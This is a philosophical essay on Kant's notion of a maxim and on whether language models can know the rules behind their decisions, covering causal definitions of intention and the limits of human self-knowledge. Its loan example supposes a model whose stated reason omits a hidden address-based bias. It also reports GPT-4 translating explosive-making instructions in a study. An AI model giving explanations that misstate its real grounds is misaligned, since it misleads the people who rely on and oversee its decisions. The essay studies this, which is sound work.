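# Whether artificial agents can know the reasons and maxims they act on

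## What a maxim is and how a language model reaches a decision

Some ethical theories judge an action by the rule the agent acts on. The best known is Immanuel Kant's, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which calls this rule a "maxim". To apply such a theory to their own conduct, people first have to know their maxims, and philosophers have long doubted how well they can. The same question now arises for artificial agents, in particular large language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they generate text and increasingly take actions.

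Suppose a loan officer asks a language model why it recommended refusing an application. The model answers that when an applicant's income is irregular, it recommends refusal to protect the lender from default. But a different rule may have governed the recommendation. Perhaps the model would have recommended approval if the applicant had the same income but lived across town. The rule the model gives when asked is its *stated maxim*. The rule that governs what it does, whether or not the model can put it into words, is its *operative maxim*. The question is whether the two match, and whether the model can know that they do.

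### The parts of a maxim

In the *Groundwork*, Kant defined a maxim as "the subjective principle of the volition" (4:400, note). He later added that a maxim is the principle on which a person does act, whereas a law is the principle on which every rational being ought to act (4:421, note). McCarty (2015) explains in *About the Groundwork* that a maxim depends on what the agent wants and how the agent understands the situation, and that the agent can go wrong in either respect, so "subjective" does not mean arbitrary here.

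The same outward act can come from different maxims. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper charges every customer the same price, even a child too young to know the going rate. He may do so because a reputation for honesty is good for business, or because he thinks honesty requires it. Mandle (2023), in *Maxims*, concludes from such examples that a maxim has to include the deed, the end it serves, and what Kant called the incentive, which is whatever the agent takes to be valuable about the deed or the end.

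A slightly simpler scheme goes back to the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who defended the then unpopular idea that Kant's very spare principle can guide action in *Acting on Principle* (1975). Singh (2022), who built a machine version of Kant's test in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, credits her with the view that a maxim consists of an act, the circumstances and the agent's purpose. It has the form "in circumstances C, I will do A in order to achieve P". The business-minded shopkeeper's maxim would then be "when customers cannot judge the price for themselves, I will charge everyone the same in order to keep my good name".

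Commentators disagree about how general a maxim should be. McCarty gives the example of someone who exercises every day after work to be healthy, a maxim that covers both rowing and cycling. Some commentators, including O'Neill, hold that maxims are always highly general and that the details belong to the agent's particular intentions. McCarty disagrees, and one of Kant's examples supports him well. A man has made it his maxim to increase his wealth by every safe means. He holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it, and from his general maxim he derives a narrower one, to deny any deposit that nobody can prove was made. Kant tests the narrower rule, so he seems to have been willing, at least sometimes, to count fairly specific rules as maxims.

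A further disagreement, over whether agents must be aware of their maxims, matters more for machines. Singh describes maxims as the principles that agents understand themselves to be acting on, which makes it hard to see how an agent could be wrong about its own. Banham (2012), in *O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing*, takes a maxim to be a standing aim behind a person's more specific policies. The person need not have it in mind at the time and might not be able to state it when questioned, but other people can infer it by connecting many of the person's actions. On Banham's reading, the maxim an agent states can differ from the one it acts on, and an agent could have a maxim without ever having put it into words. An agent could also produce a well-formed sentence of the form "in C, I will do A in order to achieve P" that has nothing to do with its conduct.

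### The universal law test

Under Kant's test for maxims, the Formula of Universal Law, we should act only on a maxim that we could also will, without contradiction, as a law for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* breaks the test into four steps, following O'Neill and the political philosopher John Rawls. Kant's example is a man who needs money. He knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it.

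1. *State the maxim.* When I am short of money (C), I will borrow and promise to repay, although I know I never will (A), in order to get the money (P).
2. *Turn it into a law of nature.* Everyone who is short of money makes false promises of this kind, as regularly as stones fall.
3. *Try to conceive of acting on the maxim in that world.* Everybody there knows what a needy borrower's promise is worth, so no lender accepts one and the practice of promising to repay dies out. But the man's plan depends on the practice, because a false promise only works on someone who takes promises seriously. He has to imagine a world in which people make such promises and in which there are no such promises to make. The maxim fails here, and he may not act on it.
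4. *If the maxim is conceivable as a law, ask whether one could rationally will to act on it in such a world.* The borrower never gets this far. Kant's example of a maxim that fails only at this step is refusing all help to others. Humanity could survive under such a law, but anyone who willed it would be giving up help that they will sometimes need themselves.

If a maxim fails at step three, the result is what Kant called a perfect duty, such as the duty never to make lying promises. A perfect duty allows no exceptions for the sake of one's inclinations. If the maxim fails at step four, the result is an imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others sometimes and to some extent.

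The contradiction arises only when the man tries to will his maxim for everyone. The lie itself contains none, and people often get away with lying promises. Kant explicitly separates this test from the question of whether the lie would benefit the man. Someone who keeps his word because he fears damage to his credit acts honestly, but on a maxim of prudence, and he would have no reason to be honest if lying became safe.

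It is less clear what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, compares a logical reading with a practical one, and rejects a third that appeals to natural purposes. On the logical reading, the imagined world is contradictory because it both contains and lacks promises. On the practical reading, the man defeats his own purpose, because he wants to get money by a promise but wills a law under which promises get nobody any money. The lying promise is wrong on both readings, but they differ on acts that depend on no social practice. Korsgaard considers a mother who, to get enough sleep, kills a baby that cries more than most at night. Killing would still be possible if every such mother did it, so the killing wrongly passes step three on the logical reading. Korsgaard therefore prefers the practical reading, and Singh explains how it handles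 the case. The mother must be alive to sleep, but under her law her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

That argument is a little strained, but it shows how much the test depends on the purpose. If the practical reading is right, the test is whether the universal law conflicts with P, so anyone who enters the wrong P checks for the wrong conflict.

Every step after the first takes the maxim as given. As O'Neill recounts, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected to Kant's rule in 1958 because any act, including a lie, fits many descriptions, and the rule is useless until somebody settles which description goes into the maxim. Kant's examples do not help, because he stipulated each person's maxim. Mandle points out that this is odd, since Kant held that we never directly observe a maxim, even our own.

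### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in text and produces new text by arithmetic. The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "beautiful" stays whole and "Leiden" splits into "Lei" and "den". The program then swaps each token for a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes new lists from the old ones, mixing into each token's list some information from the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. If anything in the model corresponds to weighing up the loan application, it happens in these activations.

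The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole process again for the next token. A long answer is therefore a long series of small predictions, each of which takes in all the text so far. In the notation that van Duijn and colleagues use, where w₁ to wₖ are the successive words or tokens, the probability of the whole text is a product:

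P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given": the last factor is the probability of the final token given everything before it.

What the layers compute depends on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. This gives the model its grammar and general knowledge. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the pretrained model on a chosen set of examples, such as sample dialogues between a user and a helpful assistant. Our lender might fine-tune a model on ten thousand past decisions. If the officers who made those decisions were harder on applicants from one part of town, the model may well learn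 the pattern, even though nobody wrote it down and the officers might deny it.

Many current models also write out a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. The model predicts each token from the text before it, including what it has already written, so written reasoning can change the answer. It also lets the model work on problems that take more steps than a single pass through the layers allows. But the model produces this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and the activations that produce a sentence can contain much information that the sentence leaves out.

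Models can act because engineers wrap them in ordinary code, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The model produces text, such as a command to reject application 311, and the harness carries out the command and feeds the result back to the model.

After reading the word "refuse", the loan officer types "Why?". The program adds the question to the conversation, and the model computes a new series of tokens, so the explanation comes from a different computation than the recommendation did. No step in the procedure looks up what decided the case and reports it. The model produces a likely continuation of a conversation containing an application, a refusal and a question. Its training included many examples of people justifying loan refusals, and it could write a plausible justification from those alone. It could do the same if a human colleague had typed the refusal in its place.

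The two computations are connected, though. While the model generates its explanation, its layers can still use activations from earlier in the conversation, including those that produced "refuse". The explanation could therefore depend on what actually drove the decision. The architecture allows this but doesn't require it, so experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

Randomness complicates this slightly. Suppose the last layer gave "refuse" a probability of 70 per cent and "approve" 30 per cent, and the program happened to draw "approve". If asked why, the model would presumably list the applicant's strengths. Those strengths may be real, and they may explain why "approve" had a 30 per cent chance. But the list would leave out the random draw that decided between the two answers.

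### Stored rules and learned behaviour

Older programs raise the problem in a much milder form. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966 to play a psychotherapist, worked by simple word substitutions, and anyone who read its rules could find the one behind a given reply. A loan program of the same type might contain the line "if income fell below 2,000 euros in any of the last six months, recommend refusal". When the officer asks why the program recommended refusal, it can print the line it just executed. If the programmer set up the printing honestly, the stated rule is the operative rule, because executing that line produced the recommendation.

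Even here the maxim is incomplete, because the line contains circumstances and an act but no purpose. The purpose (to avoid losses, say) belongs to the people who wrote the line, unless they also built a goal into the program.

Singh draws a similar contrast between two systems that give moral verdicts. Her own program runs on a theorem prover, software that derives conclusions from explicit premises, and it can list the facts it used to reach a verdict. Delphi learned to give verdicts from a collection of human judgements. An early version answered that one should commit genocide if it makes everyone happy. Singh writes that we cannot determine why it gave that answer, because no explicit theory lies behind its verdicts. Since she wrote in 2022, researchers have developed partial methods for tracing what a model's activations contribute to its output. Still, no one can find a sentence about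 irregular incomes by reading a trained model's weights. Researchers have to infer whatever rule the model follows from its behaviour or its activations, and more than one rule may fit the evidence.

Companies routinely give a model written rules through the harness, which puts standing instructions in front of every conversation. The lender's instructions could include the line about 2,000 euros word for word. The older program carried out that line directly, but the model processes it as text alongside the application, and everything it learned in training can affect the result. The model will usually follow the rule, but it may also respond to the address and cite only the income rule when the officer asks for a reason. To check whether the address affects the decision, the officer would have to submit the same application again with a different address.

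## What makes one rule rather than another the rule an agent acts on

Changing the address on the application is a way to tell apart two rules that would have led to the same refusal. Kant's shopkeeper presents the same difficulty, because he charges a child the going rate and would do so whether he cared about his reputation or about honesty. Kant adds a third possibility, that the man is too fond of his customers to favour one over another, and dismisses it as implausible (4:397). Kant then tells the reader that the shopkeeper's maxim is prudence, since "his advantage required it", which nobody watching the sale could have learned. Before asking whether a machine can know its own maxim, it helps to ask which fact about the shopkeeper makes prudence his.

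### Four candidate facts

The simplest answer is that an agent acts on a rule if the rule is written inside it and triggers the act. This fits the old loan program, in which executing the line about 2,000 euros caused the refusal. But it implies that the shopkeeper has no maxim, because there is no text in his head, and that a trained language model has none either, because its weights contain no legible sentence about incomes. It seems more natural to conclude that having a maxim doesn't require a text.

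A looser version requires only that the agent represent the rule in some form, perhaps in a brain state or a pattern of activations, and that this representation cause the act. But a representation can cause an act without the agent acting on it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, retell a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber is holding a companion on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Similarly, the instruction "refuse if the income is irregular" might make a language model more likely to refuse merely because it contains the word "refuse". The philosopher Paul Boghossian therefore requires a "non-deviant" causal chain from accepting the rule to the behaviour, but it is notoriously hard to say which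 chains are deviant.

Mandle looks instead at what the agent would have done in different circumstances. He treats a maxim as a causal law that covers a single agent. If the child had been taller, or had come five minutes later, the shopkeeper would still have charged the fair price. But suppose he had been certain that cheating could never hurt his business, as if he owned Plato's Ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. A prudent shopkeeper would then have cheated, and an honest one would not have. Neither needs to have been thinking of his maxim at the time.

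This view has difficulty explaining error. Suppose the loan model refuses anyone who earns less than 2,000 euros a month, and some applicants write their income in the German style, as "2.400". The model always reads this as two euros and forty cents, and so refuses them. If its rule is just the pattern in its behaviour, the rule is to refuse low earners and people who put a full stop in their thousands. Most people would rather say that its rule is to refuse low earners, and that it misapplies this rule. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, describes rule-following as being both guided and "normatively" constrained by something general. A bare pattern of behaviour can't provide that constraint, because everything the model does is part of the pattern and so can't count as a mistake.

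The remaining candidate is that an agent's maxim is the rule it endorses. Kant gives this view some support by holding that no incentive can move a free agent unless the agent has taken it up into a maxim (*Religion*, 6:23–24), which helps explain why people are responsible for their maxims. But Mandle describes someone who sincerely and deliberately endorses a maxim of helping others and then never helps anybody, because she overlooks the occasions or always has something else to do. He concludes that she has not adopted the maxim, whatever she says or believes. Endorsement is even weaker evidence of a language model's maxim, because the model can produce an endorsement of almost any principle on request.

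If an agent's maxim were simply the rule it endorses, the agent could hardly be wrong about it. The most workable account combines an internal cause with a pattern of behaviour. An agent acts on a rule if something in the agent reliably produces the behaviour the rule describes, and would do so in circumstances that have not come up. Investigators can test the pattern by changing the circumstances, and requiring an internal cause excludes behaviour that fits the rule by coincidence. This account does not solve the problem of error, and a Kantian may also want endorsement before holding the agent responsible. But it makes the maxim definite enough for an agent to be right or wrong about it.

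### Too many descriptions and too many rules

Someone who knew everything an agent would do would still have to choose how to word the rule it acts on. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, thought Kant overlooked this problem because he was so strict about lying that he never considered describing a lie as anything else. The borrower in Kant's example makes a lying promise, but he may also be making a lying promise to a rich bank to buy medicine for his daughter. If the maxim also included his name, his village and the date, it would fit only one person on one day, and everyone could adopt it without harming the practice of promising.

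Anscombe made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill, because one can describe almost any act so that it falls under several principles of utility. The problem therefore affects any theory that judges acts by general rules.

Kantians such as O'Neill reply that the relevant description is the one under which the agent acts. If the borrower would have lied to any lender for any purpose, the bank and the medicine are not part of his maxim, even though they are real details of the case. This reply makes Anscombe's question one of fact about the agent, so its strength depends on the account of that fact. Barbara Herman, whom O'Neill quotes in *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2010), appeals to "rules of moral salience", which people acquire as they grow up and use to pick out the morally important features of a situation before they apply Kant's test. On her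 view, an agent without such rules could misuse the test even if it knew exactly why it was acting. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, who work on ethics for machines, require instead that the rule be as general as the agent's own reasoning.

A more radical doubt comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out in detail. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

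x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic says that 5 is the answer that fits your past usage. Your record can't refute this, because every sum you have ever done agrees with both functions. An instruction you once gave yourself, such as "count out both heaps and then count them together", can't refute it either, because the sceptic can also give "count" a deviant interpretation. She even grants you a perfect memory and full access to your own mind. If you still can't find a fact that made it the case that you meant plus, she concludes that there is no such fact. Kripke presented the argument as it had struck him when he read Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he did not endorse it.

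Kripke thought that building a rule into a machine does not solve the problem. A simple processor that stores each number in eight binary digits adds correctly up to 255 and then starts again from zero, so it gives 44 for 200 + 100. Engineers call this overflow and regard the chip as an adder that has reached its limit, but one could equally say that it computes a different function perfectly. The engineers can appeal to what the designers wanted, but that is a fact about the designers rather than about the chip. That appeal helps less with a trained model, because its developers may have had no particular rule in mind. If none of the lender's ten thousand past applicants was over 75, the rule "refuse irregular incomes" fits the training data exactly as well as "refuse irregular incomes and anyone over 75".

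The most popular reply to Kripke is that you meant plus because you were disposed to give the sum if asked. One objection is that most numbers are too large for any human brain to add, so a version of quus that departs from addition only for those numbers fits all your dispositions too. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody could get it there intact. Boghossian rejects the comparison because the glass could stay the same kind of thing there, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to do the sums. Another objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if her dispositions fix what she means, 28 is the right answer for her.

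David Lewis proposed that some rules are more natural than others. Addition goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quaddition switches to something else, so addition is the better candidate for what someone meant by "plus". Boghossian doubts that the notion of naturalness used for physical properties extends to mathematical functions. Critics also object that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. This objection matters more for a model's self-knowledge than for an engineer studying the model from outside, who has to compare hypotheses anyway. If simplicity helps to fix which rule the model follows, the model may have to work out its rule in the same way as the engineer.

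Other philosophers deny that anyone can explain meaning or intention in more basic terms. Crispin Wright, for instance, holds that a person's best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends. This would explain why people seldom have to investigate their own intentions. But his account is hard to extend to a language model, because the model's judgement about its intentions may just reproduce the way people justify similar decisions.

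None of these replies has won general agreement, but the problem does limited damage in practice. Kant accepted that in natural science infinitely many conjectures fit our finite experience, and Mandle argues that the same is true of maxims and that we can have good evidence for one without certainty. Chemists do not worry in practice about laws that change next Tuesday. For the loan model, too, the serious rivals are ordinary rules, such as those based on income or address, and further trials can distinguish between them.

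### Defining purposes with causal models

Computer scientists have tried to define precisely at least one part of the maxim, the purpose P. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen 2018) describes a program for Kant's rule never to treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. For each situation, the user lists the possible actions, their consequences, the equations that connect them, the people each event helps or harms, and the goals of each action. The program counts a person as a means if something the action brings about affects that person and causes one of the goals. A person counts as an end if at least one goal benefits them and none harms them. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means also counts as an end.

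In one of their examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. Alice's happiness is a cause of Bob's goal but is not itself a goal, so the program forbids the gift. If the user adds "Alice is happy" to the list of goals, the program permits it, even though the flowers, the equations and everyone's feelings stay the same. The verdict therefore depends on the list of goals, which the user types in and which is the only entry nobody could check by looking at the scene.

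The definition of a means also matters. Bentzen and Lindner (2017), in the conference version of *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Under the definition above, diverting the trolley is permissible, because the one death does nothing to save the five. They also offer a broader definition that counts anyone the action's direct consequences affect, and under this definition diverting the trolley is forbidden.

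Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not ask for the goals. They start from the agent's beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and its utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each result. Their idea is that if an agent does something for the sake of an outcome, it would lose its reason to do it if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. More exactly, suppose the agent does *a*, and compare this with a set of alternatives, the reference set. Find a set of outcomes O such that

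EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with O fixed as *a* would have made it)

for at least one alternative *a′*, where EU is expected utility. If no smaller part of O would do, the agent intends to affect everything in O.

Kant's shopkeeper, who can charge a child the fair price or overcharge, is a convenient test. Suppose all three of Kant's possible shopkeepers value the extra money from overcharging at 2. The prudent one values his reputation at 10, the kindly one values the child's not losing money at 10, and the dutiful one values dealing honestly at 10.

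| | Prudent | Kindly | Dutiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the fair price | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Overcharges | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Overcharges, but his good name is safe | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Overcharges, but a neighbour refunds the child | 2 | 12 | 2 |

Once his good name is guaranteed, the prudent man does better by overcharging (12 against 10), so he intended to protect his good name. By the same reasoning, the kindly man intended to protect the child's money. The dutiful man has no intended outcome under this definition, because neither guarantee makes overcharging acceptable to him. He values honest dealing itself. A modeller could add "honest dealing" as an outcome and guarantee it, but then the shopkeeper would have to overcharge the child honestly, and it is hard to see what that would mean. Mandle insists that for acts done for their own sake, a maxim must include why the agent thinks them worth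 doing. The definition handles purposes well, but it seems to miss the dutiful man's maxim, the one Kant most admired.

The result also depends on the reference set. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man chooses between two jobs with equal pay. Only the first would impress his girlfriend, and only the second would please his parents. He values the pay at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and working at −1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7 to him, while the second is worth 6 and no job is worth 0. Compared with no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because staying at home becomes the better choice only if he would get both anyway (8 against 7). Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress her. If she would be impressed anyway, the second job would be worth 9, and he would be paid the same in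 either job. Both seem to be reasonable answers to "Why did you take that job?", depending on which alternative the questioner has in mind.

The intention a model attributes to an agent also depends on the model's variables. In a variant of the trolley case, the side track loops back to the main one, and the five survive only because the trolley hits a man on the loop. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting him and another for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is relative to a model. This is a new form of Anscombe's problem, because choosing the variables means choosing how to describe the act.

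Nobody can look up a trained system's utilities directly, so Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, add a definition that relies only on behaviour. On this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome guaranteed. They prove that this gives the same answer as a definition based on beliefs and utilities if the agent always takes the best action available, whichever outcome is guaranteed, and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

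Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test of intention to programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to collect a coin. In the ordinary game the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" lead to the same play, much as a shopkeeper's prudence and honesty can lead to the same prices. When researchers put the coin in front of a program trained on such levels, it kept running to the end. By this test, the program had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when the coin was put in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues concede that the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. A full test would have to guarantee every relevant combination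 of outcomes, which is impractical.

Language models are harder to test because the experimenter usually changes the circumstances by changing the wording of the prompt. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. At face value, this suggests that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named C-4, so the teaching would have been unintended. Or the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case the experimenters changed the purpose they were trying to measure.

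### Programs that store their intentions

The rule an agent acts on is much easier to identify in belief-desire-intention programs, which are software agents that keep explicit lists of their beliefs, goals and adopted plans. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990) proposed an early theory of this kind. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise it, an agent intends a result, roughly, if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will bring the result about. Ward and colleagues note that such frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and don't define it. This does little harm in a working program, because an intention there is an item in memory.

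A typical plan in such a program contains a goal, the conditions under which the plan applies and the steps to take. For the lender, these could be "limit losses", "income irregular" and "recommend refusal". This is nearly O'Neill's form for a maxim, with P, C and A in separate fields. The program can log all three when the plan runs, and an officer who asks why it recommended refusing an application can read the maxim in the log.

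Even an accurate log can mislead the officer. "Limit losses" is a label the programmer chose. Suppose the government guarantees a loan, so the lender can't lose money on it. If the plan has no condition about guarantees, the program will still refuse the loan. By Ward and colleagues' test, the program did not intend to limit losses, although the programmer probably did. The belief that the income is irregular may come from a separate trained model that has learned to rely partly on the applicant's address, but the log would show only the belief. Several plans may also have fitted the case, and the program may have run this one because it came first in the file. Engineers could record more of this, but a list of the rules that fired does not include it.

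### Agents without a single maxim

Mandle points out that people nearly always act on several maxims at once, some very general and some specific, so the question of which rule an agent acts on may not have a single answer. A shopkeeper may want both to be just and to prosper, and as long as honesty is profitable, he may never learn which he would give up if they conflicted. Kant thought that a single supreme maxim lay behind all the others, and Mandle interprets this maxim as an ideal that guides the search for unity in a person's conduct. Kant did not expect much unity in practice. He admired people who act on firm principles instead of flying about "like a swarm of gnats", but he thought they were rare.

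A trained model may have even less unity. In pretraining it learns to continue texts by many people with incompatible principles, and fine-tuning on ten thousand loan decisions teaches it the habits of every officer who made them. The model might decide by income for applicants with a salary and by address for the self-employed, and a change of wording might alter how much each feature counts, as it may have done with GPT-4. Researchers can sometimes summarise such behaviour as a weight for each feature of an application, but weights do not include a purpose. If the loan officer asked such a model for its maxim, a true answer would have to be a list, because any single sentence of the form "in C, I will do A in order to achieve P" would be false of some of its decisions.

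## How far people know their own intentions and maxims

People do not always follow a single rule either, yet they regularly tell one another why they act. A bank can ask a human loan officer why he refused an application and expect a useful answer without expecting him to be infallible. Similarly, a machine that is occasionally wrong about its maxims may still have some knowledge of them. A fair standard for machines depends on what people know about their own reasons and how they know it.

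### Kant's doubts about motives

Kant holds in the *Groundwork* that experience cannot establish with complete certainty even one case in which somebody acted purely from duty (4:407). Someone who has made a great sacrifice may examine himself as strictly as he can and find no motive except duty that was strong enough to explain it. Hidden self-love may still have been the real cause, because people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have. Kant adds that wherever one looks closely at human conduct, one finds "the dear self, which is always thrusting itself forward".

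Kant repeated the claim in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He wrote that nobody can see far enough into his own heart to be sure that his moral purpose was pure in even a single action (6:392), and that the depths of the human heart are unfathomable (6:447). Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, calls this the Opacity Thesis. Commentators usually state it as the claim that agents cannot know the ultimate grounds of their own actions.

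Kant's shopkeeper knows that he is intentionally charging a child the going rate, but he can't know for certain whether he does it because honesty requires it. Renz (2021), in *Der Schatten der Tugend. Kant über die unergründliche Tiefe des Herzens*, takes Kant to mean that we can know our moral maxims but not whether they actually motivate us in a given situation. So a person may know which maxim he professes without knowing whether it is the one he acts on.

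Ware finds two separate grounds for the thesis. The first is Kant's general limit on knowledge. Introspection shows people only how they appear to themselves, so it can't reveal the character that underlies their maxims. The second is self-deception, which Ware considers the greater threat. People who judge themselves by their actions instead of by introspection still have to interpret those actions, and they have an interest in the result. In Renz's reading of the *Groundwork* passage, by contrast, the tendency to flatter ourselves is a symptom of the limit on self-knowledge rather than its main cause.

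Kant also mentions a difficulty that does not depend on his metaphysics. He writes that many people have led long and blameless lives only because they were lucky enough to escape temptation, and that a person too timid to risk a crime may mistake his timidity for virtue (6:392–393). If a maxim depends partly on what someone would do in circumstances that have not come up, then examining his state of mind at the time, however closely, cannot establish what his maxim is. The shopkeeper would also have to know how he would behave if he could cheat without being caught. An artificial agent would face the same difficulty, however well it could inspect its own workings.

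### Whether there can be a duty to know oneself

Kant nevertheless made self-knowledge the first command of all duties to oneself (6:441). It requires people to find out whether their heart is good or evil and whether the source of their actions is pure. He warned that this means a descent into "the hell of self-cognition". But he also held that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do, and the Opacity Thesis seems to rule out knowing the source of one's actions.

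People could try to infer their character from their conduct. Kant suggested in the *Religion* that someone who has resolved to become better can look at how he has lived since then and conjecture that the change was real (6:68). Ware objects that a good record does not show how the person would act under a harder test, and that nobody can say how long the record has to be. In Oscar Wilde's novel, Dorian Gray spares a girl a scandal and takes this as proof that he has reformed, until he decides that he did it out of vanity and curiosity. Kant proposes more fully that the person should imagine his whole life laid before a judge, who can compare his conduct before and after the change (6:77). This comparison eases both of the problems Ware raises, but the person is judging himself and wants to be acquitted.

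Ware's solution relies on Kant's claim that an erring conscience is an absurdity (6:401). Kant meant that people can be wrong about what their duty is, but not about whether they have asked themselves the question. Ware concludes that the duty of self-knowledge demands an honest examination of one's life, not certainty about one's maxims. People know whether they have carried out such an examination. Self-love can distort the evidence they bring to it, but not their awareness of having made it.

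This gives people a duty they can fulfil, but it may assume too much. Halper (2023), in *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue*, objects that examining oneself with due care seems to be part of having a good disposition. Anyone who knew that he had examined himself carefully would then have evidence that his disposition was good, which he was supposed to be unable to know. People can also misjudge how careful they were. A loan officer who rereads an application before refusing it can hardly be wrong about having reread it, but he can easily be wrong about whether he read it as carefully as he would have read a friend's. Ware treats care as secondary to simply being aware of having made the examination, but an examination made without care isn't worth much.

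Berg (2020), in *Kant on moral self-opacity*, argues that Kant did not hold the strong thesis that people cannot know the grounds they act on. On Kant's account, acting from duty requires acting from a representation of the moral law, not just doing what duty happens to require. Kant describes respect for the law as the law's immediate determination of the will together with the consciousness of it (4:401, note), so the law can't move a person without her being conscious of it. If nobody could know that the law had moved her, acting from duty would become unintelligible. Berg concludes that Kant thought only that people are very often opaque to themselves. She finds the real obscurity in bad action, because people who pursue happiness have an end so indeterminate that they can't properly represent to themselves what they are doing.

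Halper replies that an agent can act with the law in mind without knowing that the law is the source of the act. Kant thought that merely reflecting on the law, or on somebody else's honest deed, can arouse respect for the law. The shopkeeper might therefore feel respect for honesty while setting his prices for the sake of his reputation. As with Davidson's climber, having a thought in mind is not the same as acting on it. Halper also cites Kant's remark that, in any deed, the agent cannot see how much pure moral content there was in his disposition (6:393), which is hard to reconcile with Berg's reading.

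Halper is more convincing than Berg about what moved the agent, but Berg's argument counts against a more extreme kind of opacity. If acting on a principle means acting from a representation of it, then an agent who could never bring the principle to mind would not have it as a maxim in Kant's sense, whatever regularities an observer might find in its behaviour.

Halper's proposal is almost the opposite of Berg's. He points out that whenever Kant states the thesis, he denies that we can know we acted from moral principles, but never that we can know our failures. Ware notes the same asymmetry in passing. Halper explains it by Kant's view that no theory can describe how a moral principle, which lies outside the world of the senses, causes an event within it. Selfish conduct needs no such cause. Another, simpler explanation is that a person can show a motive was impure by finding one selfish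 incentive that played a part, but to show it was pure she would have to rule out every possible one.

Discovering a failure can still be difficult. Halper discusses another scholar's example of a woman who believes that she should help people who are struggling. She sees her colleague Ted trying to open his office door with his arms full, and notices that helping him would make her miss the lift. It then occurs to her that Ted would never go out of his way for her, and she concludes that she has no duty to help him. She still holds her principle, but she has redescribed the circumstances so that it no longer applies. If she ran the universal law test at that moment, she would run it on the wrong maxim. On reflection she may realise that she was being selfish, and Halper's version of the thesis allows for this. But he accepts that self-deception remains a threat, and someone in her position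 has a strong incentive not to reflect.

### Knowing an action by deciding on it

Kant's doubts are about what ultimately moves people. They leave room for more ordinary knowledge, such as knowing that one is opening the window and is doing it to let in some air. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is about this kind of knowledge. She held that people know what they are intentionally doing "without observation".

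Anscombe's first example is the position of one's limbs. People can usually say without looking whether their knee is bent, and they don't work it out from a tingle in the knee. She still called this knowledge, because a person could be wrong about it. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces the example to the late notes of Ludwig Wittgenstein, Anscombe's teacher, for whom "knowing" in such cases means something like being able to say. Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'*, points out that the example differs from intentional action, because being aware of a bent knee doesn't help to make it bent, whereas what a person takes herself to be doing helps to make her movements the action they are.

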